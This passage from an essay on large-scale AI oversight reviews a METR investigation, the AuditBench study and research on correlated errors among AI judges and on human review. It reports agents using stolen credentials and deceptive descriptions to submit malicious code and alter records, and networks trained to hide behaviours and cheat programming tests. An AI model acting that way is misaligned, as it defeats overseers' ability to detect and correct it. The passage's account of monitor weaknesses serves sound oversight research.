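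The AI readers also tended to see events as the agents did. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying. They may have adopted the agents' view partly because much of the text in the transcripts is an agent's own account of why its next step makes sense.

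About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to judge the conduct of its own copies. They noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

### What the investigators could check

Some questions had answers that the investigators could verify.

| What they checked | How | Result |
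|---|---|---|
| Whether the first 285 or so transcripts covered the attack | Traced 15 messages about it to the agents that wrote them | 3 authors found (OpenAI later found 6) |
| Whether the final 1,300 covered the message board | Traced 100 random messages | The exact action found for 93, a likely author for 6 more |
| Whether estimated times of events were right | Hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others | Median error 12 seconds, worst about nine hours |

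The first check suggested that the investigators had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, so OpenAI gave them a much fuller set for their third visit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, says they learned only then that agents had successfully altered some records, and how the agents had divided up their work. They reached a decent understanding of much of this on the final day. In the second check, one failure in 100 rules out a gap of more than about 5%, which is close to what METR concluded.

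The investigators had no such check for the agents' motives. METR warns that its account of those motives rests partly on anecdotes that AI readers chose and summarised, and may be too charitable. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes, but the reading would have taken 34 years.

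Greenblatt concludes that overseeing AI agents is getting harder, even with the help of better AI models. This is one person's impression of one incident, although few people have tried anything comparable. The conditions were favourable in some ways, since the agents reasoned in ordinary language and the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from their AI readers.

### Labels written by machines

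AI systems can also help explain what is happening inside a flagged network, for instance by labelling the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. An overseer who sees an active feature labelled "forged documents" will probably assume that it responds to forged documents in general.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested that assumption on Google's Gemma-3-27B. Serbian suits this test because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences and selected features that had topic labels and responded to both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. The next table shows how often those features failed to respond to the same meaning in another form.

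| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired skier in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. The selection favoured English and Russian, which may exaggerate the gap between them and Serbian but can't explain the difference between Serbian's two alphabets. A related feature may sometimes respond instead. Even so, an alarm that depends on one labelled feature would miss more cases among people who write in a less common language, and the overseer couldn't tell this from the label. This is a problem when the overseer is checking whether networks treat people fairly.

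Writing labels also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to search a large collection of texts for each new dictionary. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone. At best, its descriptions agreed with the existing labels for 52% to 56% of features sampled from the whole dictionary. With a small model and a late layer, agreement fell to about 5%. The existing labels are themselves guesses based on examples, so a description that agrees with them may still be wrong.

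More ambitious systems choose their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one that seemed competitive with human experts at explaining what parts of a network do, on six tasks from the research literature. But the experts' explanations were already published, so the system may have remembered or guessed some of them. It could not rely on memory to explain an overseer's networks, because no explanations of them would have been published.

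### Agents that audit other networks

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by training networks to have known hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours. One version gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the networks not to admit to the behaviour.

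The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a network, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
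| Conversation, plus an attempt to make the network more honest by altering its activations | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the network to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Some tools made the auditor worse. When researchers pushed a network towards honesty, it often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them. The auditor could also fail to use helpful evidence. In a network that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same tool did help with one version of a network that was sceptical of AI regulation, where it raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

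The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the networks had been trained. It averaged 51.3% on networks that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had received the milder training against confession. On networks that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool helped much. Nobody knows which of these a real hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. However, a newer model might be a better auditor.

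The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because every network had a planted behaviour and the auditor knew it was looking for one. If an overseer sent such an auditor to all 10,098 flagged networks in the invented population, its guesses would include a correct one for about 57 of the 99 faulty networks, at the best success rate. Somebody would have to check about 100,000 guesses, of which roughly 1 in 1,800 would be right.

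Giving auditing agents access to a network's internals has had mixed results so far. Natural language autoencoders helped agents investigate one deliberately misaligned network. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools of this kind, such as models trained to answer questions about activations, do not clearly help.

### When the reader makes the same mistakes

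A second AI reader is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two readers both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the readers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each reader clears 10% of faulty networks. If their errors are independent, both clear the same 1%, or about one of the 99 networks behind the true alarms. If the correlation is 0.3, both clear the same 3.7%, or about four. If they make identical mistakes, the second reader catches nothing the first missed, and about ten get through.

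Gorbett and colleagues measured how often 15 language models made the same mistakes when judging whether simple statements were true or false. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. When linear probes on the models' activations made the judgments instead, the figure fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The errors they did make overlapped at least as much as the models' errors.

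Choosing readers from different developers did little to reduce shared mistakes. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both readers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It varied far more from one pair of models to another, between 0.5% and 29%, so an overseer would do better to look for accurate readers first. These models judged fixed statements. Their errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing, as in the METR investigation.

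Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and the formula for the effective size of a sample of related networks applies to them too:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online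 shops, also found that its 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their mistakes than inaccurate ones do, and that models from the same developer share more than models from different developers. In the invented population, the worst case would be an AI reader built from the same base model as the networks it judges, because it could have the same fault it is supposed to detect.

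An overseer can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true one in 6 of those, the overseer can be certain of 6 shared mistakes but can't tell the other 4 from correct answers. The METR investigators could have asked their AI readers to judge both "this agent had permission" and "this agent did not have permission". This test would not have caught a reader that had fully taken the agent's side, because it would have accepted the first statement and rejected the second.

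### How well people review

When nobody fully trusts the machines, the usual remedy is to have people check the alarms, but people have trouble with long runs of false ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. About 1% of the alarms in the invented population are true, so if reviewers did equally badly, they would dismiss about 30 of the 99 true alarms. Reading a report on a network is a different task, though, and in a later experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, people missed far fewer rare items when they could go back and correct an answer.

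People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, which researchers call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
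|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. This matters for any plan where an AI sorts the alarms and a person confirms its verdicts.

Many coding agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. This rate does not show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. Anthropic still worried that people stop paying attention after many requests, so it built an AI reviewer to make some of the decisions. The reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.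 It is unclear whether the AI reviewer is better than the users, because we do not know how many of those cases they would have caught.

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review that evidence before the system goes into use.

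This is a serious problem for legal duties of human oversight such as the one in the EU's AI Act, because a company could formally comply by giving a tired reviewer a stop button. It is a weaker argument against human review in general, because some arrangements work and Green's own test would allow them.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments to find out when combining people with AI helps. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A reviewer who knows less than the system about the case under review is therefore likely to make the result worse.

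AI has also helped sort scans successfully in breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Kristina Lång and colleagues first reported in 2023, an AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Compared with having two radiologists read every scan, this cut the reading by 44% and found at least as many cancers (244 against 203, in groups of about 40,000 women). But a person still read every scan, the radiologists were experts, and biopsies showed who was right. Someone overseeing a million networks usually has none of these advantages.

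Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is of limited help. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested this with veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Setting rules and reading samples

People can stay in charge without judging every case. They can decide what the AI readers look for and what happens after each verdict, then check a sample of the verdicts. This seems the right division of labour for a large population of networks, though it needs some care.

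Suppose an AI reader correctly recognises 57 of the 99 true alarms and clears the other 42 along with almost all the false ones. A person who reads 300 randomly chosen cleared cases, at 15 minutes each, will spend 75 hours and have about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 42 mistakes. Finding one would show that the AI reader makes mistakes, but nearly all of the 42 networks would remain in use.

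Planted cases measure the AI reader more efficiently. The overseer can slip in 50 networks known to be faulty and count how many the reader clears. If it clears 21, it is missing roughly 28% to 56% of such faults, and no person has had to read anything to find this out. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The weakness is that the test only covers faults somebody has already thought of.

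That is a reason for people to keep reading some cases in full. The writer Robin Sloan, commenting on the METR investigation, observes that an AI system given a pile of documents answers the questions it was asked, while a person who reads them also comes up with new ones. The investigators' first searches for deception missed the altered records. They found the records by following up odd examples, and only then wrote a search for them.

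The most important rule may be the one for networks whose alarms nobody has read yet. Letting them all run amounts to approving them when the queue is long, while stopping them all takes a sound network out of use with every false alarm. The overseer could set the rule by use, so that a flagged network may still sort holiday photographs but may not assess loans until someone has looked at it. The order of reading also matters. If alarms were spread evenly across networks, about 150 of the 10,098 would concern the 15,000 most downloaded, and one person could read those in a week, but some of the remaining alarms may concern networks that decide who gets a mortgage.

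### Who answers for a fault that nobody read

A person who nominally oversees an automated system may take the blame when it fails. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the operator's inattention was the immediate cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

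It would be unfair to treat a reviewer with 10,000 alarms in the same way. The people who set the threshold, chose how many reviewers to hire and decided what happens to unread alarms had much more control over the result. The organisation that runs the network should answer for those choices, which it can do only if it has recorded who made them.

Under fault-based liability, a company that worries about lawsuits might prefer to have fewer alarms, because an unread alarm in a log suggests that the company could have known about the danger. Strict liability removes much of this incentive, because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, takes this approach for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. The injured person must still show that the product was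 defective and caused the harm, but a court may presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as if it were the maker, which may include some companies that fine-tune networks.

Opacity could still protect a manufacturer. The directive generally allows the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a developer might claim this about a hidden fault in a large network. That defence would be hard to sustain if an alarm had gone off and nobody had read it.

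The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic network but not applicants wrongly refused loans by ten lenders. Those applicants would have to sue under discrimination or data protection law, and would first have to find out that a fault existed.
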